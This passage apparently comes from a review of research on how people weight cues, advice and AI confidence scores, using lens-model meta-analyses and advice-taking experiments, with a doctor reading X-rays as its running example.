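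The product of matching and consistency, G·Rs, measures how well people use the information in a task, and it averaged .66. If a new AI score raised predictability by .15, achievement should rise by about .10, provided people used the larger set of cues equally well. They may use it less well. Matching averaged .88 in environments with two or three cues but .71 in those with more, and G·Rs was .72 with three cues and .58 with more than three. Suppose a task has three cues and a predictability of .70, and adding a score raises predictability to .85. If G·Rs fell from .72 to .58, achievement would go from .50 to .49. This calculation is pessimistic, because the tasks with more cues also differed in other ways, and a doctor reading X-rays already uses more than three cues.

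### When one cue deserves most of the weight

Karelaia and Hogarth also grouped environments by the pattern of their true weights. They called a pattern *non-compensatory* if each cue's weight was greater than the sum of all the smaller weights, and called all other unequal patterns *compensatory*. For example, weights of .60, .25 and .10 are non-compensatory, but the weights in the 1965 experiment (.50, .33 and .17) are compensatory, because the two smaller ones add up to exactly .50.

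| True weights | Environments | Achievement | Predictability | Achievement as a share of predictability | Matching | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42 | .66 | .82 | 80% | .91 | .81 |
| Compensatory | 88 | .57 | .79 | 72% | .84 | .83 |
| Non-compensatory | 54 | .51 | .84 | 61% | .80 | .74 |

People's achievement was lowest in the non-compensatory environments, even though these were the most predictable. Flattened weights would explain the drop in matching. Random errors in the weights would not, because they should lower matching about equally for all three patterns, at least when the cues are uncorrelated. Flattening would not explain the lower consistency, but Peterson and Pitz observed that people keep switching between guesses about which cue matters, and this would both lower consistency and flatten the weights.

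A strong AI score alongside weak human cues creates the same pattern. In the earlier example, where the score had a validity of .8 and the doctor's impression .2, the best weights were .79 and .12. The pooled results suggest that doctors would waste more of the available information here than when the score is only about as good as their own impression. As AI systems improve, more jobs will resemble the last row of the table.

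However, the figure of .51 is not a forecast for such jobs. With two cues, any unequal weights count as non-compensatory, so this group includes tasks where one cue is only slightly better than the other. A doctor can also copy an AI's answer directly, while a student who relies on the length of a line has to work out what number it stands for.

### How much people learn, and from what

In environments where people could learn over several blocks of trials, mean achievement started at .41 and rose by .18 over about 103 trials. The next table divides these gains by type of feedback. "Own weights" means information about how the person had been using the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth call this cognitive feedback, a narrower use of the term than Adelman's. The rows overlap because some studies used more than one type of feedback.

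| Feedback | Environments | Achievement at the start | Gain | Achievement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | .33 | .26 | .59 |
| Outcomes | 99 | .44 | .15 | .59 |
| Own weights | 25 | .34 | .21 | .55 |
| Task information | 33 | .23 | .29 | .52 |

These raw gains are misleading because the people with task information, who gained the most, also started lowest and still finished lowest. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore used regressions that adjusted for starting level and features of the task, such as the number of cues. In these regressions, task information added about .08 to .12 to the gain in G·Rs but had no significant effect on the gain in achievement. Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback had no significant effect on either gain. The case for telling doctors how an AI score relates to the truth is therefore reasonable, but weaker than it appears from the raw gains.

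The result for outcome feedback is puzzling because people do learn from outcomes. The 57 people in the 1965 experiment ranked three unfamiliar cues correctly after 40 trials, and in *Learning in a changing environment* people kept up with changes in what the cues meant.

Part of the explanation is that the regressions tested whether people improved more with outcome feedback than without it, not whether they improved. Only ten environments had no feedback, and they were probably unusual. Someone who sees unnamed cues and never learns an outcome cannot tell whether each cue is positively or negatively related to it, so the people who improved without feedback must have drawn on something else, such as prior knowledge of the subject. The lack of a measurable benefit in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that people learn nothing from outcomes.

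The average also combines easy and hard tasks. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, review many studies in which outcome feedback produced no learning when there were more than two or three cues, or when the relations were nonlinear. In some complex tasks, feedback made performance worse. Brehmer attributed these failures to people lacking the mental tools for probabilistic tasks. Todd and Hammond attributed them to the feedback, because a person who learns that a prediction was too high still doesn't know which cue's weight to change.

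Niu and Harvey favour Todd and Hammond's explanation because people learn faster from outcomes when the cues are advisers' estimates of the answer. People can then see directly from an outcome how far off each adviser was. An AI's "fracture, 80%" is also an estimate of the answer, so people may learn more about an AI score from outcomes than the pooled average implies.

People can also learn things that a correlation doesn't measure. In Niu and Harvey's own experiments, people forecast inflation for unnamed countries from real past data. Those who saw the true figure after each forecast became less prone to forecast too high and less overconfident, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. But their forecasts also became more erratic, so their overall accuracy didn't improve. A lens-model analysis would show only the extra noise, not the improvement. A doctor could learn from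 outcomes that a score is always ten points too high, but use it less consistently from one patient to the next.

### Laboratory and field studies

Achievement was similar in the 208 laboratory environments (.56) and the 48 field environments (.52). Matching, a measure of how well people understand the task, was higher in the laboratory (.83) than in the field (.74), but every field environment had more than three cues, compared with 24% of the laboratory ones. Among environments with more than three cues, the difference in matching was no longer significant, and people were more consistent in the field (.84) than in the laboratory (.78). The number of cues therefore seems to matter more than whether the task is real.

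Cues were also more redundant in field tasks. They were correlated to some degree in every field task that Karelaia and Hogarth could classify, but uncorrelated in 62% of the laboratory tasks. When redundancy was high, G·Rs was .83 in environments where people could learn and .46 where they could not. When cues were uncorrelated, the values were .73 and .72. Karelaia and Hogarth concluded that redundancy is crucial for successful learning. If so, practice should be especially valuable with an AI score, because the score overlaps with the doctor's own reading of the image.

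The evidence for this is thin. It compares different people on different tasks, with only about a dozen highly redundant environments in each group. Most of the learning experiments used uncorrelated cues and people generally improved, so the nearly equal figures for those cues don't mean that people learned nothing from them. Perhaps people who judged without training mostly had familiar cues and already knew something about them. Where people could learn, G·Rs was higher in the field (.81) than in the laboratory (.70), which surprised Karelaia and Hogarth. But only some of the 48 field environments involved learning, so little is known about how people learn cue weights at work.

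Experts did not achieve more than novices. After allowing for differences between their tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent but did not match the true weights any better. Experts did seem to have more knowledge that the linear models did not capture. C, the correlation between the residuals of the two linear models, averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices. Part of this gap may be artificial, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero for the many experimental papers that did not report it.

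The doctor in the earlier example, who gave equal weight to their own impression and a somewhat better AI score, needed a C of about .31 to match the score alone. The average expert's C of .17 would raise that doctor's achievement only from .57 to about .64. Some experts surely have more extra knowledge, but a hospital should not assume that its doctors do.

### Correcting for measurement error

The overall average of .55 also depends heavily on experiments that trained people. In the 67 environments where people had no opportunity to learn, mean achievement was .44. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out all studies with feedback or learning, arguing that managers and physicians often don't find out whether they were right. Mean achievement across the remaining 31 studies, which covered 49 tasks,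 was .39. These lower figures are a better guide for a doctor who seldom sees a second scan.

Kaufmann and colleagues then corrected for measurement error, which weakens any correlation. If a doctor gives different answers to the same X-ray on two days, or if the second scan sometimes misses a fracture, the doctor's judgments will correlate less with the recorded outcomes. The basic correction is:

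corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the judgments × reliability of the criterion)

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. If it is .73 for the judgments and .90 for the criterion, correcting for unreliability raises an observed achievement of .40 to .49.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .39 | .45 |
| Matching | .63 | .77 |
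| Consistency | .77 | .85 |
| Predictability | .73 | .81 |

Correcting for an unreliable criterion is fair to the doctor, who shouldn't be blamed for a fracture that the second scan missed. Correcting for unreliable judgments is harder to justify if the aim is to know how accurate doctors are, because errors caused by a doctor's inconsistency still affect patients. The corrected achievement is closer to what judges could achieve if they always gave the same answer to the same case. It also depends on assumptions, since many studies did not report reliability. For those, Kaufmann and colleagues used .73 for medical judgments and .90 for judgments in education and psychology. The corrected components multiply to .53, well above the corrected achievement of .45, so it would be unwise to put them back into the lens model equation.

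The correction also changes the estimated benefit of replacing people with linear models of their own judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues put this benefit at .07 without the correction and .23 with it. But the .23 compares a corrected value for the models (.62) with the *uncorrected* achievement of the people (.39). Using the people's corrected achievement (.45) would reduce the benefit to .17. The evidence that the models do better is stronger than the evidence for how much better they do. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the models did better on average in every type of environment they compared. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that models did better overall, though not in every task.

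### Individual differences and nonlinear judgments

Few papers reported results for each person, so Karelaia and Hogarth had to use the average for each environment. The pooled results, like the average weights in the 1965 experiment, therefore can't show whether most people would somewhat underuse a strong AI score or a few would ignore it.

Karelaia and Hogarth also had to rely on linear models, which can make a regular but nonlinear strategy look inconsistent, as may have happened in the air traffic study. The average consistency of .80 therefore partly measures how well linear models fit people's judgments, and training people to be more consistent may help less than the equation suggests.

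The lens model equation also doesn't account for some errors being more harmful than others. Missing a fracture may be much worse than putting a healthy wrist in a cast, but achievement is a correlation and doesn't reflect that difference. A doctor who treats every doubtful wrist as broken could have lower achievement than a colleague and still do less harm.

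## Experiments on learning which advisors are accurate

Advisors differ from other cues because their estimates are in the same units as the person's own. If a colleague puts the chance of a fracture at 80% and the doctor puts it at 50%, the doctor can see how far apart they are, and a second scan will show whose estimate was closer. Niu and Harvey expected people to learn faster from advisors than from ordinary cues because each outcome reveals a separate error for each advisor.

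Advisors may also state how confident they are, and people may wonder about their motives. Bonaccio, in *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, treats an advisor's expertise, confidence and intentions as separate influences on how people use advice. An AI confidence score resembles such advice, so experiments with advisors may be a better guide to how people weight it than experiments with shapes.

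### How far people move toward advice

Researchers usually ask for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. One sample question in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) is when the Suez Canal opened. The person has guessed 1905 and the advisor says 1830. If the person's final answer is 1885, the weight of advice is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or about .27. The canal opened in 1869, so this answer is 16 years off, while the average of the two estimates would have been less than two years off.

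The average weight given to advice in Yaniv's first study was also .27. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw another student's estimate for each event and answered again. They received no feedback, but they earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Twenty-eight of the 30 gave the advice an average weight below .5, although it came from students much like themselves. Psychologists call this tendency to favor one's own estimate *egocentric discounting*.

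The right weight depends on the advisor's accuracy. If neither person's estimates are consistently too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is:

best weight of advice = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

The last column of the table allows for errors that correlate at .5, as they might if both people looked at the same evidence.

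| Advisor's typical error compared with one's own | Best weight, unrelated errors | Best weight, errors correlated at .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | .80 | 1.00 |
| Three quarters | .64 | .77 |
| Equal | .50 | .50 |
| One and a half times | .31 | .14 |
| Twice | .20 | .00 |

If an advisor's errors are unrelated to one's own, a weight of .27 would be appropriate when the advisor's typical error is about 1.6 times as large. Yaniv's students therefore treated their peers as much less accurate than themselves.

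Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, connected advice to cue learning. They gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task, then stopped the feedback and offered advice. By Yaniv's account, people moved about 20–30% of the way toward the advice. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, but even experienced judges took some from novices. Harvey and Fischer thought people were reluctant to reject help completely.

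Experts can sometimes benefit from a novice's advice. An advisor whose typical error is twice the expert's should still get a weight of .20 if the two people's errors are unrelated. But two people who learned the same task from the same cues will probably make some of the same errors, and the novice's advice may then deserve no weight. If so, the experts made the same error that people make with abstract cues, giving a weak cue too much weight.

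### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the advisor's. This fits the finding that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, since they could recall more evidence for their own answers. However, knowledgeable people also make smaller errors, so they should give the same advice less weight anyway.

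Two experiments by Harvey and Harries (2004) suggest that access to reasons is only part of the explanation. In the first, people were worse at combining forecasts from better-informed advisors if they had already made their own forecasts, apparently because they included their own in the combination. In the second, people gave extra weight to their own forecasts even when these were unlabeled, and also to forecasts falsely labeled as theirs. They could hardly have remembered their reasons for forecasts they had never made, so a sense of ownership seems to matter too.

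Preventing people from forming an opinion can remove the bias. Yaniv (2012) describes studies in which only some participants could form their own estimates of the calories in various foods. According to Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, the "blindfolded" participants, who could not, weighted other people's opinions without bias and were more accurate than those who could. This shows that having an opinion of one's own can reduce accuracy overall. A doctor's reading of an X-ray may still contain information that the AI lacks, so the finding doesn't mean that doctors should stop looking at X-rays.

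Discounting may also be a sensible defence against bad advisors. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that outside them, trusting too easily can do serious harm. For example, suppose honest advisors are as accurate as the person, but one advisor in five tries to mislead and makes errors three times as large. If the person cannot tell them apart, the average variance of the advisors' errors is .8 + .2 × 9, or 2.6 times the person's own. The best weight for all advice is then 1/3.6, or .28, which is almost exactly the weight Yaniv's students used.

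Yaniv also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their initial estimate, which makes sense if very different advice is more likely to be misleading. In a 1995 study by Lim and O'Connor that Yaniv cites, people also gave their own forecasts more weight than statistical ones, which suspicion of motives can't easily explain. A doctor may therefore discount an AI score without being suspicious of the system or its manufacturer.

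### How discounting differs from flattening

Egocentric discounting and flattened weights are different errors, and discounting can reduce accuracy much more. Suppose a doctor's and a colleague's estimates each have a typical error of 10 points, an AI's have a typical error of 5, and all the errors are unrelated. The best weights are proportional to one divided by the error variance, so the AI should get four times as much weight as either person.

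| How the doctor combines the estimates | Own estimate | AI | Colleague | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | .17 | .67 | .17 | 4.1 |
| Flattened (halfway to equal weights) | .25 | .50 | .25 | 4.3 |
| Discounted (half the best weight on each advisor) | .58 | .33 | .08 | 6.1 |
| AI only | .00 | 1.00 | .00 | 5.0 |

Flattening makes little difference here, and the doctor who flattens still does better than the AI alone. The doctor who discounts does worse than the AI alone, despite knowing that the AI is four times as useful as the colleague. A researcher who compared only the weights of the two advisors would miss this error, because their ratio is correct.

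When the advisor is less accurate than the user, flattening gives the advice too much weight, and discounting reduces that excess. Discounting could therefore protect an expert from a poor system, but it could also prevent a novice from benefiting from a good one.

### Learning from outcomes who is accurate

Earlier research had found that people who were not told the outcomes combined several forecasts less accurately than a simple average would. In *Combining forecasts*, Fischer and Harvey (1999) gave people the outcomes and found that they learned to weight the forecasters appropriately, which is evidence against any strong flattening of the weights. But random error kept people's combined forecasts from being significantly better than the simple average. Bootstrapping removed this error and outperformed the average.

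A little inconsistency is enough to produce this result. If two forecasters have unrelated errors, typically 10 and 15 points, the best weights are .69 and .31, which give a typical error of 8.3, compared with 9.0 for the simple average. A person who knows the best weights but adds random slips of about 3.5 points does no better than the simple average. As in the pooled lens-model studies, inconsistency limited people's accuracy more than lack of knowledge did.

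Fischer and Harvey then gave people each forecaster's average percentage error, updated after every period. With this record, people did outperform the simple average. A hospital could similarly display an AI system's running record beside its answers, so that doctors would not have to track it themselves.

Harvey, Harries and Fischer's *Using Advice and Assessing Its Quality* (2000) examined separately how well people know which advisors are accurate and how well they use that knowledge. Participants received advice from four sources, made a judgment, and estimated the probability that each piece of advice was correct. Combining the advice according to these estimates gave better answers than the participants' own judgments. Neither the order of the two tasks nor superficial differences between the advisors had a significant effect.

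People used advice better, but did not assess it better, when some advisors had biases opposite to the usual human ones. The paper's explanation is that using advice from several sources is mentally demanding, and that unusual advisors make it easier to remember how much weight to give each one. Harvey and Harries (1999), in *Using advice and assessing its usefulness*, had already pointed out that a gap between how well people use advice and how well they assess it matters for the design of automated advisors.

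This is the reverse of what Gluck and Bower found with symptoms, where people's diagnoses were more accurate than their estimates for single symptoms. The difference may arise because people can check an advisor's answer directly against the outcome, but can't check a symptom that way. A survey of doctors could therefore give too favourable an impression of how they use an AI score. Harries and Harvey (2000), in *Taking advice, using information and knowing what you are doing*, suggest that people asked about their weights may describe how they think they ought to judge, which is another reason for caution about such surveys.

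In four studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) measured how people weighted advice and how much they would pay for it. Advisors' reputations formed quickly, and a good reputation appeared easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv also reports that people gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both.

It is reasonable to give errors somewhat more weight than right answers. For the doctor deciding whether answers marked "90%" were right 90% or 70% of the time, one error offset about four right answers. A stronger asymmetry would distort the comparison between advisors. Suppose a person's rating of an advisor moves a fixed fraction of the way toward 100% after a right answer, and twice that fraction of the way toward zero after a wrong one. Advisors who are right 95%, 80% and 60% of the time will then have average ratings of 90%, 67% and 43%.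 The 35-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst advisors becomes a difference of about 48 points in their ratings, so this habit would work against flattening.

In the two experiments of *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions* (2003), Budescu and colleagues gave people advisors who differed in how many cues they had seen and how accurate their past forecasts had been. People's final estimates resembled a weighted average in which both differences affected the weights. This rules out completely equal weights but is compatible with flattening.

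Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, found that people neglect redundancy among advisors, as they do with abstract cues. In three studies, people's confidence depended on how much their advisors agreed but not on the correlation between the cues. Agreement is weaker evidence when advisors share information. If two equally accurate advisors' errors correlate at .8, averaging their estimates reduces the error variance by only 10%, compared with 50% if the errors are uncorrelated. An AI's agreement with a colleague should therefore reassure a doctor less if both relied on the same image.

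People lose the advantage of seeing each advisor's error when the outcome is not in the same units as the advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval game with two AI advisors. One recommended how many aircraft to send to attack and the other how many to keep for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and the final score reflected all their decisions together. They changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong advisor and revised decisions that had little to do with the failure. A doctor faces a similar problem when an AI recommends a treatment, because the patient's recovery doesn't show what another treatment would have achieved.

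### Judging an advisor without feedback

People can learn something about an advisor even if they never see the right answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) reports that Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people evaluate an advisor using the cases where they are confident of their own answer. An advisor who disagrees on a case that seems obvious is probably wrong.

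How well this works depends on the person's own accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers, one advisor is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are unrelated to the person's. The table shows how many cases with each advisor an ideal observer would need to tell the two advisors apart by two standard errors.

| What the person compares the advice with | Agreement with the 90% advisor | Agreement with the 60% advisor | Cases needed with each |
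|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 90% | 60% | 15 |
| Own answers that are right 95% of the time | 86% | 59% | 20 |
| Own answers that are right 80% of the time | 74% | 56% | 54 |
| Own guesses | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

A doctor could therefore learn almost as much about an AI's accuracy from each obvious fracture as from each second scan. But this assumes that the AI is as reliable on difficult images as on obvious ones. If it does well on the obvious ones and badly on the rest, the doctor will trust it most on the difficult images, where it is least reliable.

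Correlated errors are an even greater problem. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an independent advisor who is right 90% of the time would agree with the doctor only 74% of the time, while an advisor who repeated all the doctor's answers would agree 100% of the time. A doctor who judged advisors by agreement would prefer the second, who adds no information. To investigate whether a similar preference could produce echo chambers, Jaquiery (2021) tests how far people treat agreement as a sign of good advice when they have no feedback.

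### Advisors who state their confidence

An advisor's stated confidence is useful only if people know how often that advisor is right at that level of confidence. Suppose one colleague is right 70% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, and another is right 85% of the time when claiming to be 70% sure. A doctor who takes both claims at face value will follow the first, although the second is more likely to be right. Correcting for this is a configural problem because the meaning of "90%" depends on who says it, so the doctor needs to see enough outcomes for each colleague separately.

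Taking an advisor's stated confidence at face value can also make a combined judgment too extreme, even when both opinions favour the same answer. If the doctor thinks a fracture is 60% likely and an independent colleague says 90%, multiplying the odds (1.5 × 9) gives 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. If the colleague is right only 70% of the time when saying 90%, the combined odds are only 3.5 to 1, or about 78%.

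Budescu and Yu found that advisors' stated confidence was among the best predictors of how confident their listeners became. This would happen if people took stated confidence at face value, if they discounted every advisor's confidence by the same amount, or if the more confident advisors really were more accurate. To find out whether people correct for overconfidence, an experimenter has to give them advisors who state the same confidence but differ in accuracy, and let them see the outcomes.

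### AI systems and people as advisors

Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgment, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. Steyvers and Kumar object that participants decided only once whether to rely on the algorithm and never learned the consequences. Later experiments in which people made this decision many times did not find a general aversion to algorithms. In one of these, Liang and colleagues (2022) found that people could take an algorithm's accuracy into account.

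Steyvers and Kumar suggest that the earlier participants may have judged the algorithm's accuracy correctly but failed to compare it with their own. For example, a doctor who sees an AI miss one fracture in five may reasonably think less of it, but forget that they miss one in four themselves. To learn how to use an advisor, people need to know how accurate they are as well as how accurate the advisor is.

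In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they made forecasts for a city, such as the number of applications for a grant. The advice they saw was labeled as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert. A single weight fitted to all the forecasts made with each source was .65 for the enterprise AI and .55 for each of the others. The 95% intervals overlapped widely, at .42 to .79 for the enterprise AI and about .36 to .71 for the other two.

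Averaging each person's weight of advice reversed the order: the averages were .38 for the enterprise AI, .41 for the personal AI and .44 for the human expert. The two methods give different orders because the fitted weight counts a forecast more heavily when the advice is far from the person's initial estimate. For example, someone who moves 10% of the way toward advice 10 units away and 80% of the way toward advice 100 units away has an average weight of .45 but a fitted weight of .79. The higher fitted weights suggest that people moved proportionally further toward distant advice, the opposite of what Yaniv found. Perhaps some participants knew that their first forecasts were wild guesses.

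None of the differences between the averaged weights was statistically significant. Liu and Sinchaisri also wrote all the advice in advance and used different forecasting tasks for each source, so the results don't show that people trust one kind of advisor more than another. Participants saw the outcome after each round with a single source, but they had only two such rounds per source, too few to learn much about its accuracy.

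When both AI systems gave advice, participants put a weight of .35 on their own forecast, .37 on the enterprise AI and .28 on the personal AI. In some rounds of a later part of the game, Liu and Sinchaisri set the two AIs' advice equally far from the right answer, one above it and the other below. Anyone who averaged the two and ignored their own forecast would have been exactly right, but participants were off by an average of 24.9. This shows that a person's own estimate can add error to advice that would otherwise average out to the right answer. It is not a measure of irrationality, because participants had no way of knowing that the AIs' errors would cancel.

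Participants also had to decide whether to get advice. In ten rounds, they could see the personal AI's forecast only by typing a code before time ran out. They obtained the forecast in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and they had ten seconds, but in only 20% when it had ten characters and they had eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 participants did not obtain it in any of these rounds. If doctors have to open a separate window to see an AI score, some may never see enough scores to learn whether the system is accurate.

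## Experiments in which people learn from AI confidence scores

Early experiments on AI confidence scores mostly tested whether people respond to the scores. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports that people in a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy were more likely to trust an AI's answer when its score was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Researchers usually assumed that the score was calibrated, so such experiments could not show whether people would learn to read a misleading score differently. To test that, researchers have to vary what the scores mean and let people see which answers were right.

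### Four kinds of score

Li and Steyvers studied how people learn from AI confidence scores in a 50-trial experiment with coloured dots. Each of the 200 participants saw one of four kinds of score and earned a cent for every correct judgment of whether the AI was right. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so someone who accepted all its answers would have judged half of them correctly.

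| Score | Typical score of a right answer | Typical score of a wrong answer | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned a lot in 50 trials, which took about nine minutes. When the score was overconfident, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

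None of the four scores was calibrated. Even the standard score's distributions imply that answers marked 60% were right about 96% of the time, and answers marked 70% almost always. People therefore only had to find a cut-off and accept the answers on one side of it, without learning what each percentage meant.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. People began below chance, at 42%, which means they were reading the score in the usual direction. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who judged 60% or fewer of the last 20 answers correctly as a non-learner. By this standard, 44% of people failed to learn the reversed score, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. The standard is rough, because someone who guessed every time would pass it about one time in eight. If the non-learners were at chance by the end, the learners must have been right about 84% of the time, which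 would mean they used the reversed score almost as well as others used an ordinary one.

This fits Brehmer's finding that people try a rising line before a falling one. The failure rate is still strikingly high, given that the reversed score was exactly as informative as the standard one and feedback came immediately after every trial.

### Baseline trust and sensitivity to the score

Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with two quantities for each person. Their equation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 90% has about 2.2. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds.

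log-odds of the AI being right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the displayed score

Here b is *baseline trust*, which raises or lowers the person's belief at every score, and w is *confidence sensitivity*, which is how strongly the belief changes with the score. Someone who takes the score at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. A negative w means the person's belief falls as the score rises.

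After each trial, the model compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong) with the person's belief. It then changes both quantities by a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

change in b = learning rate for b × (outcome − belief)

change in w = learning rate for w × (outcome − belief) × log-odds of the score

Before any feedback, the estimated averages were .60 for b and .69 for w. A person with these values would expect the AI to be right 65% of the time at a score of 50%, and 89% of the time at a score of 90%. People therefore began by taking high scores nearly at face value, but trusted low-scored answers too much. The starting values of w varied widely (standard deviation 1.8), so the average may describe few individuals.

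Suppose this person sees "90%" from the overconfident AI and the answer turns out to be wrong. The person's belief was .89, so the error is −.89. The fitted learning rates after a wrong answer in this condition were .46 for baseline trust (b) and .05 for sensitivity (w). As a result, b falls from .60 to .19 and w from .69 to .59, and the next "90%" will seem 82% likely to be right, down from 89%.

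By trial 50, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident score and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one, so people had corrected for the bias in both directions. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the three ordinary scores and fallen to −1.2 for the reversed one. That −1.2 combines learners, who averaged −2.15, with non-learners, who averaged .01. The non-learners had apparently stopped using the score without learning to read it in reverse, though some may have been using it in opposite directions and cancelling each other out in the average.

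Learners and non-learners also differed in how quickly they changed w. After a right answer, the learning rate was .14 for learners and .04 for non-learners. After a wrong answer, the rates were .50 and .015. The two groups had similar learning rates for baseline trust, so a non-learner could adjust their overall trust in the AI about as readily as a learner and still miss that the confidence score was reversed.

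Li and Steyvers also found that learning rates depended on whether the AI had been right, and concluded that people learn most from the most informative errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With the overconfident score, for example, the learning rate for w was .55 after right answers and .05 after wrong ones. But wrong answers in this condition usually had scores near 50%, where the log-odds are near zero, so they would barely change w at any learning rate, and the data contain little information about how fast people would have learned from them.

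### How much weight people gave the score

Li and Steyvers do not give the value of w that a perfect learner would reach, but it follows from the distributions they used. On the log-odds scale, the scores of right and wrong answers formed two bell curves with means 2 units apart and standard deviations of .5. Dividing the distance between the means by the variance gives the slope:

correct w = 2 / .5² = 8

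Rounding the displayed scores to the nearest 10% lowers the correct value only slightly, to about 7.6. The fitted values of 2.7 to 2.9 are little more than a third of that, so people seem to severely underuse a strong cue.

But random errors in people's answers also affect the fitted slope. The model assumes that someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right will accept its answer 80% of the time. Accepting it every time makes the fitted slope steeper than the slope of the person's beliefs, and sometimes pressing the wrong key makes it shallower. Someone who always used the best cut-off but pressed the wrong key on one trial in 20 would have a fitted w of about 2.8, however well they understood the score.

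The learning rule would also take far more than 50 trials to reach 8, because its errors shrink as it improves. Starting from .6 with a learning rate of .3, near the average fitted rate for w, it would reach only about 2.5 by trial 50. A person with a slope of 2.8 could therefore still be learning at a reasonable speed.

A better test is the confidence score at which people switched from rejecting an answer to accepting it. In the model, belief equals 50% at this score, and the score's log-odds are −b/w.

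| Score | Best cut-off | Cut-off implied by the average b and w |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | Accept above 48% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | Accept above 66% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | Accept above 29% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | Accept below 59% |

Because the display showed only multiples of ten, the learned cut-offs for the standard and underconfident scores would lead to the best possible decisions. The learned cut-off for the overconfident score is wrong only at "70%". That score appeared on about 6% of trials, and the AI was right on about a quarter of them. Applying this cut-off consistently would give the right decision on 94% of trials, compared with 97% for the best cut-off.

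People were actually right on 86–88% of trials with the three ordinary scores. Most of the shortfall must therefore have come from people applying their cut-offs inconsistently or having cut-offs far from the average. This resembles the pooled lens-model results, in which people usually had roughly the right weights but didn't apply them consistently.

The experiment gives no sign that people undervalue an AI score when it is all they have. But it can't show whether they would undervalue it beside other evidence, because the score was the only useful cue. The score was also exceptionally good. Its log-odds had a correlation of about .89 with whether the AI was right, compared with only .35 for the calibrated score in an earlier example, which was spread evenly over six values from 60% to 98%. A doctor using that calibrated score would see many more misleading cases, and would also have the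 wrist itself as evidence.

### Learning without outcomes

Seeing the outcomes seems essential. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects with an AI assistant. The assistant displayed no confidence score, so people could learn only how good its advice was in general. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Jones and colleagues then measured how often it persuaded people in a fifth.

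Across the experiments, people who were told the right answer after every conversation followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people learned nothing useful about which assistant to trust. With feedback, reliance began high and fell when the assistant made mistakes, rather than building up gradually as the assistant proved accurate.

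In other experiments, people have learned about advisors without feedback by noticing whether an advisor agreed with them on questions where they felt sure. This method could not work in the first two of Jones and colleagues' experiments, because the person had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly and the other two incorrectly. A perfect assistant would agree with the person on two of the four, and so would one that was always wrong. People may get better clues in real work, but a doctor whose confident readings are often mistaken would have a similar problem.

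The effect of the assistant's record did not depend on conversation. Jones and colleagues also tested a fixed message that gave only the recommended answer, and a good record raised people's reliance on it by a similar amount. They suggest that people had simply learned the validity of a cue. If so, people hadn't learned it completely. On a two-choice question, an advisor who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, so someone who had fully learned the cue's validity from four failures would never have followed the unhelpful assistant.

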